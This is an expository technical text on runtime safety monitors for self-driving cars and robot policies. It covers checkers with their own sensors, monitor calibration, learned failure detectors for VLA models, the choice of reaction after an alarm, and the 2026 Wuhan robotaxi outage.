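Törngren and colleagues recommend that a car's safety supervisor have its own highly reliable sensors, separate from those of the main driving system. In their design, the supervisor also receives the main system's list of objects and its planned path, and can compare this path with the car's actual motion. They caution that simpler and more defensive perception may catch some of the main system's mistakes but may also create new hazards through false alarms.

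### Checkers with their own view of the road

Two published designs give the checker its own picture of the surroundings, but they use it differently.

*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a checker that calculates its own free space from sensor data. The checker passes a planned path to the motors and steering only if the whole path lies inside that space. Otherwise it blocks the path and a backup system takes over.

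The checker can block safe paths because it is simpler than the planner and draws obstacles less precisely. For example, if the cart is 70 cm wide and the planner finds a 90 cm gap beside a pillar, the cart can fit. But if the checker draws the pillar 25 cm too far into the gap, it calculates a gap of only 65 cm and blocks the path.

Mehmed and colleagues solve this by sending the checker's free space to the planner, which then plans only through areas that both have marked as free. On the cart, the checker's free space would show the gap as too narrow, so the planner would choose another route. If a fault made the checker's free space too large, the planner would still stay within its own. The drawback is that the planner has to detour around obstacles that the checker has drawn too large.

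The researchers used a computer proof to show that this removes such false alarms. The proof treats free space and paths as abstract objects and assumes that the planner and the checker do not fail at the same time. The researchers deliberately left out cases in which the checker approves an unsafe path. At the glass door, a planner and a checker that relied on laser scanners would both mark the doorway as free, so the free area they had in common would include it.

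*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety check that compares lists of obstacles rather than paths. The main driving system uses neural networks to detect objects. A separate safety layer groups laser measurements into obstacles by their geometry, without machine learning. If the safety layer finds an obstacle in the car's way that the main system has missed, the car brakes.

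The safety layer doesn't classify obstacles, because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Such a layer would have been useful in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman its test car struck and killed.

Because the geometric method is simple, Bansal and colleagues could work out when it is certain to detect an obstacle. With the laser scanner in their simulation, an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres is always detectable if

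y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

This guarantees detection of the back of a car, 0.75 m high, from 21.2 m away. Assuming a delay of 0.01 s and braking at 7.5 m/s², the approaching car can stop within that distance, less a safety margin of 0.1 m, from speeds up to 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

The team tested a version of this design, called Synergistic Redundancy, in a simulator. A car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 m away, with ten runs for each combination. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked from the start of the run. Some of these runs still ended in a collision because the car started too close to stop. The researchers created the detection faults artificially inside the safety layer, so the tests measured how well the car responds to a known fault, not how reliably it finds real ones.

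One condition of the guarantee is that each laser beam returns from the first obstacle it meets. Bansal and colleagues discuss how fog, rain and dust might prevent this. Glass also violates the condition, so their method would not guarantee detection of the cart's door.

| | Mehmed and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker calculates | Its own free space | Its own list of obstacles |
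| What it compares this with | The planned path | The main system's list of obstacles |
| Response to a dangerous mismatch | Blocks the path and uses a backup system | Brakes |
| Planner drives into an obstacle that both systems have detected | Blocks the path | Does nothing |
| Closed glass door, laser scanners only | Approves the path | Finds no mismatch |

### Better controllers and less effective monitors

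Simplex seems to let engineers test the checker once and then update the main controller as often as they like. Suppose tests show that the checker prevents 76 per cent of the crashes the controller would otherwise cause. After each update, the engineers would only measure how often the controller would crash without the checker, then multiply by 0.24 to estimate how often it would crash with it.

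Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this reasoning in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). The reasoning fails if training changes which mistakes the controller makes. In an invented example, a controller creates 80 dangerous situations that the monitor can handle and 20 that it can't, so the car crashes 20 times. More training cuts the first group to 10 but raises the second to 25. The controller now creates 35 dangerous situations instead of 100, but the car crashes 25 times.

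To find out whether this happens in practice, Terrosi and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved five versions from different stages of training, C1 to C5.
2. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without a monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The scenarios combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.
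3. The researchers replayed the same runs with a monitor that used its own laser scanner and no machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and triggered emergency braking. The brakes worked only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so an earlier false alarm could not change the course of the run.

The share of these crashes that the monitor prevented is its coverage. The table shows three of the five versions.

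| | C1 | C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 71% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

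With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. Engineers who assumed that coverage stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 for C5, which is 39 per cent too low.

The monitor still helped every version, and the monitored car was safer with C5 than with C1. Without the monitor, several versions crashed the simulated car more than once every two kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that real cars behave this way or that such reversals are common. They trained a single series of controllers and present the result as proof that the effect can occur, which undermines a safety argument that assumes it can't. They conclude that developers must test the controller and monitor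 together after every change to the controller, which takes far more work than testing them separately.

### False alarms and the cost of caution

Terrosi and colleagues designed their simulation so that the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause any. On a real road, a monitor could also cause crashes. Mehmed and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes suddenly for no reason and is hit from behind.

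The simulated monitor would probably have braked far too often for real traffic. In normal traffic with C5, it raised a false alarm in 0.6 per cent of the simulation steps in which there was no danger. At ten steps a second, that is an average of one false alarm every 17 seconds, although several may have come in a row.

Builders can reduce false alarms by making the checker wait for confirmation, but the vehicle keeps moving during the wait. If the cart's checker requires two more ultrasonic readings, 0.1 s apart, before it brakes, the cart travels another 0.4 m, so the safe distance rises from 1.2 to 1.6 m. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was also meant to reduce false alarms.

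The alternative is to drive more slowly, which can be impractical. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for bad weather: a car lowers its maximum safe speed to about a third of normal in haze and a tenth in dense fog. For the car in their simulation, a tenth would be about 1.8 m/s, slightly faster than walking. A robotaxi company would probably stop its service rather than drive that slowly.

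They accept that their safety layer makes a car slower and less comfortable, but argue that simple software at least makes these drawbacks predictable. For instance, engineers can calculate how much a better laser scanner would raise the safe speed, which they cannot do for a neural network. Simple software also runs fast. In their tests, the safety layer took 7 ms on average to detect obstacles, compared with 69 ms for the corresponding step in the main system.

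### Rules that are hard to write down

A checker can enforce only rules that somebody has turned into a calculation. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) tries to turn the UK Highway Code, the official rulebook for British road users, into such calculations. Some of the code's rules translate well. The code requires enough clear road ahead for overtaking, so the paper calculates how far away the nearest oncoming vehicle must be when the car starts to enter the other lane. For leaving a motorway, a checker can test whether the indicator was on for, say, five seconds before the car crossed into the exit lane.

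Some rules are vague, conflict with one another or rely on common sense. Checking a rule may also require information about a car's planned manoeuvre. For example, if the indicator is on but the car stays in its lane, the driver may have forgotten to turn it off or may be waiting for a gap.

Törngren and colleagues report that a main lesson of their work is that it is difficult to write constraints that cover all relevant hazards. They suggest two partial remedies. The supervisor can estimate the overall risk as the car drives, which may catch situations that no specific rule covers. The company can also limit where the vehicle drives, since a cart that stays in one warehouse, for example, needs fewer rules than a car on public roads.

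Supporters of simple checkers reply that an incomplete set of rules is still useful. Most of the robots that Zizyte and colleagues tested had no written safety specification, but they still found serious bugs by using basic rules taken from the documentation or from normal behaviour. Bansal and colleagues argue that developers can add protections one at a time and that each one makes the car safer. This is true only if each new rule rarely intervenes when it shouldn't.

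One safety layer for self-driving cars acts only when the main system fails to detect an obstacle, because that is the only kind of mistake it can judge. If a deer jumps into the road and the main system misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the main system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting the deer may be better than a more serious crash with another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two.

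This restraint keeps the checker simple but limits which rules it can enforce. The checker can enforce "Do not hit anything" using only distances and speeds, but to enforce "Do not pass a school bus while its stop arm is out", it must recognise a stop arm in a camera image, which usually takes another neural network.

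## Monitoring learned perception and robot policies

Engineers cannot use rules about distances and speeds to check whether a robot arm is packing a box properly. Nobody can specify the correct output for such a task in advance, so they monitor it with statistics from earlier runs or with another trained model. They often monitor a policy, a program that turns observations into actions. The VLA models that control robot arms are policies.

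Most of these monitors calculate a score while the robot works and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. There are four common kinds:

| What the monitor checks | Input | Score | Threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Camera images, or the policy's internal numbers | Distance from the training data | A high score among successful runs | Failures in scenes that look familiar |
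| Consistency | Successive planned movements | Disagreement between them | A high score among successful runs | A wrong plan that the policy sticks to |
| Progress | Images so far and a description of the task | Whether the task is advancing | A yes-or-no answer, or a tuned limit | Harm that comes before progress stops |
| Predicted failure | The current images and the planned action | Estimated risk of failure | Usually a high score among successful runs | Hazards that are missing from the prediction |

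### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Many of these monitors set their threshold using a method called conformal calibration. Suppose the cart has made 99 successful trips, and its builders want at most 5 per cent of future successful trips to cause a false alarm.

1. They run the monitor on a recording of each trip and note the highest score it reaches.
2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
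3. They calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of trips, α is the permitted share of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 0.95 × 100 = 95.
4. They use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, so a higher score triggers an alarm.

If the next successful trip is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 per cent. That 5 per cent is an average over possible sets of calibration trips, so a particular set can give a somewhat higher or lower rate. The limit is per trip, so a cart that makes 200 successful trips a day could still stop needlessly about ten times.

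The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 trips is equally likely. The assumption can fail if the builders change the lighting, move the cart to another warehouse or update its planner. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a monitor for long robot tasks, warns that the monitor's guarantee depends on calibration runs that match the conditions of use.

The builders also need at least 19 runs to guarantee a 5 per cent limit. With only ten, the formula requires the 11th smallest score, which does not exist. Even if they used the highest score, the guaranteed limit would be 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

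Conformal calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. After calibration, a monitor that ignored the robot and gave each run a random score would meet a 5 per cent limit on false alarms but detect only about 5 per cent of failures. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a guarantee about detecting failures would require recordings of failed runs too.

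*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) presents a monitor that sets limits on both kinds of error. On tasks new to the monitor, the limits held in up to 86 per cent of runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for other methods.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A policy is more likely to fail in situations that differ from its training data. A monitor can look for such differences in the camera images or in the numbers that the policy calculates from them.

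Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the numbers in the last layer of a VLA, just before it produces a movement. Before the robot starts work, they run the model on its training data and record the average μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. During a run, the score for a new list of numbers f is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

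(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

For a single number, the score is ((f − μ)/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a number averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives a score of (6/2)² = 9. With many numbers, the formula also gives a high score to unusual combinations of individually normal values. The model has a separate list of numbers for each step of the planned movement, and the monitor uses the highest score from any list.

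But unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. Agia tested detectors on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three detectors that measured how much the images differed from earlier ones raised an alarm in all of these successful runs.

Input can also look familiar when the situation is dangerous. A closed glass door gives the same scan as an open doorway, which the cart has passed through many times, so the score stays low.

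### Sentinel's consistency detector

Agia and his colleagues first published his monitor, Sentinel, in 2024. It combines a consistency detector with a progress detector. Agia tested it on diffusion policies, which, like π0.5, refine random numbers into movements.

These policies plan a short sequence of movements, let the robot carry out the first part, and then plan again. Successive plans therefore overlap. If each plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out eight before the next plan, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. The consistency detector, called STAC, uses this overlap:

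1. Each time the policy plans, it generates a batch of possible plans from the same observation.
2. STAC compares the overlapping part of the new batch with that of the previous batch. It calculates a statistical distance, which is close to zero if both batches contain the same mix of movements.
3. It adds this distance to a running total for the run.
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia set this at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

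STAC needs batches of plans because a policy may have several good options. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, two single plans could differ greatly by chance, although nothing is wrong. Two batches with the same mix would have a distance close to zero. If the mix kept switching between mostly left and mostly right, the total would rise quickly.

In the box task, STAC detected 99 per cent of erratic failures and raised no alarm in 94 per cent of successful runs, counting familiar and unfamiliar boxes together. It did much worse when the robot kept to a wrong plan, stalled or drifted steadily off course. In simulated tests where most failures were of these kinds, it detected only 44 per cent of failures.

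### Sentinel's progress detector

For failures with consistent movements, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check progress:

1. The monitor collects camera images at regular intervals from the start of the run.
2. It sends them to the model as a video, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit.
3. The model works through the evidence in text and then answers "ok" or "failure". There is no numerical threshold.

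The elapsed time helps the model distinguish a slow robot from one that is stuck. When Agia gave GPT-4o only one image in the box task, the model classified every successful run as a failure, but with a video it classified 91 per cent of them correctly.

Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. In the tests where STAC alone detected 44 per cent of failures, the combination detected 93 per cent, with a 7 per cent increase in the false alarm rate. Agia also tested a real robot that pushed a chair into place, with ten failed and ten successful runs:

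| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among the policy's plans (baseline) | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten failures are too few to show that Sentinel detects nearly all failures. A monitor that detects only three in four would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. The team calibrated STAC for this task on ten runs, which is also too few for a 5 per cent guarantee. The team measured detection times from the start of the run, so they do not show how much warning an operator would get. Agia says that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

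### A failure detector for VLA models

STAC is hard to use with large VLA models because generating many plans takes too long. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compare just two plans, the one the robot was following and the next one. They divide the difference by the robot's speed, because a deviation of 1 cm matters more when the robot is inserting a part slowly than when it is swinging its arm across a table.

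A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so they also smooth the score. Each new score is 90 per cent of the old score plus 10 per cent of the latest measurement. If the disagreement suddenly jumps to a higher level, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to get more than halfway to that level. Smoothing therefore avoids some false alarms but delays real ones.

Their complete detector, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either this score or the score for unfamiliar input is too high. They tested it on two models, π0.5 and X-VLA, in six real tasks with about 80 runs per policy. The three baselines were STAC, a measure of the randomness in the policy's plans, and a measure based on the policy's training error. The table gives results for π0.5 in three of the tasks. In the table, a score of 1 means some threshold would catch every failure without a false alarm.

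| Task | STAC | Plan consistency alone | Unfamiliar input alone | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack T | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Kitchen | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

In the Kitchen task, adding the second detector made the result worse because many alarms about unfamiliar input were false. Seligmann and colleagues still prefer the combination because it performed more evenly across all the tasks and both models.

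They measure detection time on a scale from 0 (the start of the run) to 1 (the end), and count a missed failure as 1. VLA-FAIL's detection time, averaged over a range of thresholds, was 0.10 for Stack T, 0.28 for Kitchen and 0.49 for Cups. They do not measure the warning time before a failure, because they consider the moment of failure arbitrary when a robot can try again.

The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's images are unfamiliar and its plans are unusually random, and it still predicted 91 per cent of failures. If two detectors each have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, an alarm that needs only one of them can have a rate of up to 10 per cent. An alarm that needs both has a rate of at most 5 per cent, but it may come later or not at all. The paper recommends accepting an alarm from either detector when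 a failure could endanger people.

### Comparing the scene with reference pictures

Engineers can also describe progress with pictures. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained image encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures of similar scenes usually have similar embeddings, so a condition such as "the gripper is holding the object" counts as true if the current picture's embedding is close enough to that of a reference picture.

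Embedding Temporal Logic combines these conditions with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the cart, a rule might be "eventually reach a scene like this picture of the loading bay, and never reach one like this picture of the stairs". In one example from the paper, the gripper must not hold the object. The distances from a reference picture of an empty gripper are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the monitor raises an alarm.

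The researchers report F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed events:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of misses. With eight correct detections, two false ones and two misses, F1 is 16/20, or 0.8. They ran three sets of tests:

- In a simulated driving task, the monitor scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on reaching a goal and avoiding an obstacle. It also identified the order of two goals correctly in every run.
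- In three simulated tasks with robot arms, it averaged 0.82. Two methods that detect unfamiliar images averaged 0.79 and 0.75. The results varied from 0.59 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for picking up and placing an object.
- In five recordings of real robot arms, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. It got the order of steps right in four of the five.

The last comparison is weak evidence about current vision-language models, because Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024. The F1 scores measure agreement with the correct labels, not how early an alarm would come.

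Kapoor and colleagues use conformal calibration differently from Sentinel. They calibrate on moments when a condition is known to be true, so the guarantee limits how often the monitor misses it. In the driving task, the threshold set this way raised the share of goal moments detected from 83 to 93 per cent, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent. If the condition is a danger, such as a scene with stairs, the guarantee limits missed alarms. However, the builders need recordings of the danger, and the guarantee again assumes exchangeability.

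This monitor might help at the glass door if the cart had a camera, because the builders could supply pictures of the closed door showing its frame and handle. It would work only if the encoder gave open and closed doors clearly different embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues list the need for this kind of separation as a main limitation.

### RoboMonitor

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a progress monitor developed at Siemens. The monitor uses the task instruction and recent camera images to estimate the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. It doesn't use the policy's internal numbers, so it can monitor different kinds of robot software.

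Robot recordings rarely have labels that mark failures. The researchers therefore first trained the model on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings, partly by having it predict features of later images from earlier images and the robot's commands. They then trained it on a small number of labelled runs from four tasks and tested it on 66 others:

| | Phase identified correctly, 52 labelled runs | Failure score, 52 labelled runs | Failure score, 100 labelled runs |
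|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 93% | 46 | 72 |
| Robometer, trained the same way | 89% | 59 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained the same way | 87% | 46 | 61 |

The failure-detection score is average precision, where 100 is perfect. With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor was the best at identifying phases but worse than Robometer at detecting failures, so good phase recognition is weak evidence that a monitor detects failures well. Gemini Robotics ER 2, given a few examples but no extra training, scored 33 on failure detection.

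The researchers also used RoboMonitor to trigger recoveries while robots worked. It detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels, and 11 of 12 in 40 simulated trials of sorting tools. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in either setting. However, a monitor that triggered an unnecessary recovery once every 20 trials on average would still have about a 13 per cent chance of triggering none in the 40 real trials. Ajith and colleagues report no warning times and leave conformal calibration for future work.

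A progress monitor of this kind would usually react too late at the glass door, because the cart approaches the loading bay at the expected speed until it hits the glass.

### Predicting the result of an action

Predictive monitors try to raise an alarm earlier. *ReAP* (2026) uses a trained model to estimate what the robot's situation will be after a proposed action. The estimate is a list of numbers, not a picture, and a second part of the monitor uses it to calculate the risk of failure before the robot acts. *FARM* (2026) takes an existing model that predicts what happens next and trains only a small detector on its internal numbers. The paper also describes ContactGuard, a monitor that predicts harmful contact.

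The cart must start braking 0.5 s before an impact, so if such a monitor takes 0.3 s to calculate a prediction, the prediction must cover at least the next 0.8 s. Predicting further ahead gives more time to brake, but small errors in the prediction can grow with each step.

The prediction also depends on what the model has learned and what the sensors detect. At the glass door, a model trained on the cart's laser scans would predict that the cart rolls through the doorway, because it did so after every similar scan in the training data.

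### When the monitor shares the policy's mistakes

A policy can be confidently and consistently wrong. In the simulated tests described earlier, several VLAs reached for an object's old position. A VLA making this error may plan the same smooth movement each time. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Monitors that read a policy's internal numbers also cannot distinguish situations that produce the same numbers. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed runs to estimate the chance of failure from these numbers. In simulated tasks new to the monitor, a failed run received a higher score than a successful one in 78 per cent of comparisons, against 74 per cent for the best baseline, which suggests that the numbers contain useful information about failure. But if the policy's numbers are the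 same for a cup and for the empty spot where it stood, SAFE must give both the same score. The proof about timing monitors applies here too, with internal numbers in place of times.

RoboMonitor avoids part of this problem because it processes the images itself. It would still miss an object that the cameras don't show, and its training data may have the same gaps as the policy's. If neither model has been trained on images of glass doors, both may treat one as an open passage.

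Calibration runs can also contain mistakes. If the cart reaches the loading bay after scraping a shelf, a program that checks only the destination will record a success. Enough runs like that would raise the threshold until scraping a shelf no longer triggered an alarm.

### Answers that come too late

Learned monitors differ greatly in speed. The table shows how far the cart would travel at 2 m/s during one check, based on times the researchers measured on their own computers. The first two times do not include the time the policy needs to run.

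| Monitor | Time per check | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Under 1 ms | Under 2 mm |
| VLA-FAIL | 1 to 3 ms | 2 to 6 mm |
| RoboMonitor | 180 to 200 ms | 36 to 40 cm |
| GPT-4o in Sentinel | 14 s on average | 28 m |

The GPT-4o time comes from Agia's original tests and includes sending the video to a remote server. STAC can also be slow, because the policy must generate extra plans. According to *SAFE*, generating ten plans instead of one took 1.5 times as long with the VLA π0 and 2.2 times as long with π0-FAST. *Foresight* names computing time as a key limitation of predictive monitors.

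A slow monitor's result can be correct for the scene it analyzed but out of date by the time it arrives. If the monitor runs on the same processor as the policy, it may also delay the robot's next movement.

A monitor can hang too. If it sends a message only when it detects a problem, the motor controller cannot distinguish a hung monitor from one that has found nothing wrong. The builders should require a verdict for every image, including "no alarm", and have a timing monitor stop the cart if a verdict is late. They should measure the deadline from when the camera took the image, because a verdict, like a ROS 2 message, can arrive promptly but be based on old measurements.

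Suppose a monitor on the cart takes 200 ms to run and has a deadline of 300 ms. If it correctly reports an obstacle, the cart travels 0.4 m before the brakes come on and another 1 m while braking, or 1.4 m in total. If the monitor hangs, the cart needs 1.6 m to stop, the same as after a planner hang.

A vision-language model that takes 14 seconds to respond is too slow to meet any useful deadline for collisions. Sentinel therefore uses STAC to detect urgent, erratic failures and the vision-language model to detect when a robot is stuck or making no progress. The builders could set a deadline of a fraction of a second for STAC and perhaps 30 seconds for the vision-language model. A slow answer about progress would then not stop the robot, but a lost connection eventually would.

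## What happens after the alarm

So far, the cart has responded to nearly every alarm by braking. That works in an empty warehouse corridor at 2 m/s. A robotaxi on an elevated road or a two-legged robot carrying hot soup may need to respond differently, and each possible response relies on assumptions about what has gone wrong and what is nearby.

| Reaction | Assumption about the fault | Assumption about the surroundings |
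|---|---|---|
| Reset | A restart clears it, and it doesn't return at once | Nothing goes wrong while the computer restarts |
| Switch to a backup | The backup doesn't share it | The backup has time to take over, and its sensors can detect the hazards present |
| Controlled stop | The brakes still work | The machine can safely stand where it stops, and the traffic behind can stop too |
| Pull-over | The machine can still perceive, plan and steer | There is a free place within reach |
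| Request for human help | The link works, and the machine can wait | Somebody is available and knows enough to decide in time |

The responses that leave a vehicle in the best place also require more of its systems to work. A car can stop in its lane with little more than brakes, but it needs perception and planning to pull over, and the alarm may mean that these are unreliable. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over because its world model was wrong.

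Backups have a similar problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that proposes a framework for making robots safe to deploy, warns that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or power. On the cart, a backup planner that used the same laser scanner would also steer toward the glass door.

### What a restart can cure

A reset returns a program's working memory to its starting values. This fixes a hang or a corrupted value if the cause was a rare coincidence. If a flipped bit makes the cart's planner hang once in 10,000 hours, the restarted planner will probably run for another year. But a reset doesn't repair a damaged map file that the program reloads from disk, or remove a design fault. Mars Pathfinder worked again after each reset, until the same priority inversion returned.

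At the glass door, a reset achieves nothing. Suppose an ultrasonic checker has stopped the cart 10 cm from the glass, and the builders have chosen a reset as the reaction:

1. The reset wipes the occupancy grid, so every cell goes back to a probability of 0.5.
2. The laser light passes through the glass again. The first scan lowers the cell containing the glass to 0.40, which is below the threshold for free space.
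3. The planner finds the same free corridor and commands 2 m/s straight ahead.
4. The checker blocks the command, and the cart resets again.

This continues until somebody opens the door. The motors should get no power until the checker is running, because if the checker takes a second longer to start than the planner, the cart hits the glass. The reset can also destroy useful evidence, since it would erase the ultrasonic echo if the software had entered it in the map.

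*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a limit on automatic recovery attempts, because they add wear, delay and work for people. A planner that hangs by chance once every 10,000 hours on average has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of hanging again within a minute. If it does, the cause is almost certainly still there, and the cart should wait for a technician.

Restarting also takes time. If a car is moving at 20 m/s and its computer needs 20 s to reboot, the car will travel 400 m in that time, so something else has to control it until the computer is running again.

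### Minimal risk conditions

A minimal risk condition is the state an automated vehicle moves to when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can reach, which may still be considerable. News reports often use the term to mean a complete stop. For instance, ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes a mechanism that stops the vehicle completely when its system detects a potential risk or loses confidence.

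According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the right response to an alarm depends on the machine and its task. A balancing robot, for example, falls over if it cuts its motors. The machine may need to stop, retreat under control, hold a stable posture, set down its load or hand control to a person.

A stopped car isn't necessarily safe either, because the traffic behind it is still moving. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 70 m to stop. Most drivers will notice the car in time, but the risk of a crash grows with every minute it stands there. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,200 cars an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to react. In ten minutes, 200 drivers approach the stopped car, and the chance of a crash is about 2 per cent. In two hours, 2,400 drivers approach it, and the chance is about 21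 per cent.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Traffic police began receiving calls about them at around 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 cars stopped, citing a traffic police officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. Some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026).

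During the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, the cars' doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because vehicles were passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually pressed the SOS button and got out. Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

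A passenger named Lu told reporters that he had spent nearly two hours in a car on an elevated road before it drove itself to the shoulder, according to *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Wang quotes a passenger with the same surname, possibly the same man, who said that his car left the carriageway only after the SOS system responded. So at least one car was able to pull over later that evening, but it may not have been able to when it first stopped.

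### What stopped the cars in Wuhan

The police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, without details. The Paper was the source of a more specific explanation, that the cars had stopped themselves after a safety self-check. In the passage HK01 reproduces, unnamed industry insiders say the cars had "very likely" met an unexpected situation that triggered the check, and they call the stop a proactive safety strategy. Nothing in the passage indicates that the insiders worked for Baidu or had examined the cars' records, so their explanation was an informed guess.

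Later articles were less cautious. On 9 July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with their cloud servers and that this had triggered a "minimal risk strategy". A lost connection is plausible, since customer service staff had told passengers about a network problem. Wang reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication failure more likely than a failure of the driving software, though he was giving an opinion from outside the company.

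Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that regulators had completed an industry-wide review in late June, but that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, but the company still hadn't explained the cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the self-check explanation remains unconfirmed.

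Several causes could have looked the same from the roadside, and each would need a different repair:

- If a self-check found a real fault, the monitor worked, but stopping in a fast lane was a poor reaction.
- If the self-check raised a false alarm, its threshold or its input needs correcting.
- If the cars stopped because a heartbeat from the servers was missing, the timing monitor did its job, and the rule attached to it stopped cars that could still drive.
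- If the driving software itself hung, Baidu needs to find out why that happened in so many cars at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of an intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why its cars sometimes added to congestion during a power cut. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also request a confirmation check before it crosses. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed and the answers were delayed.

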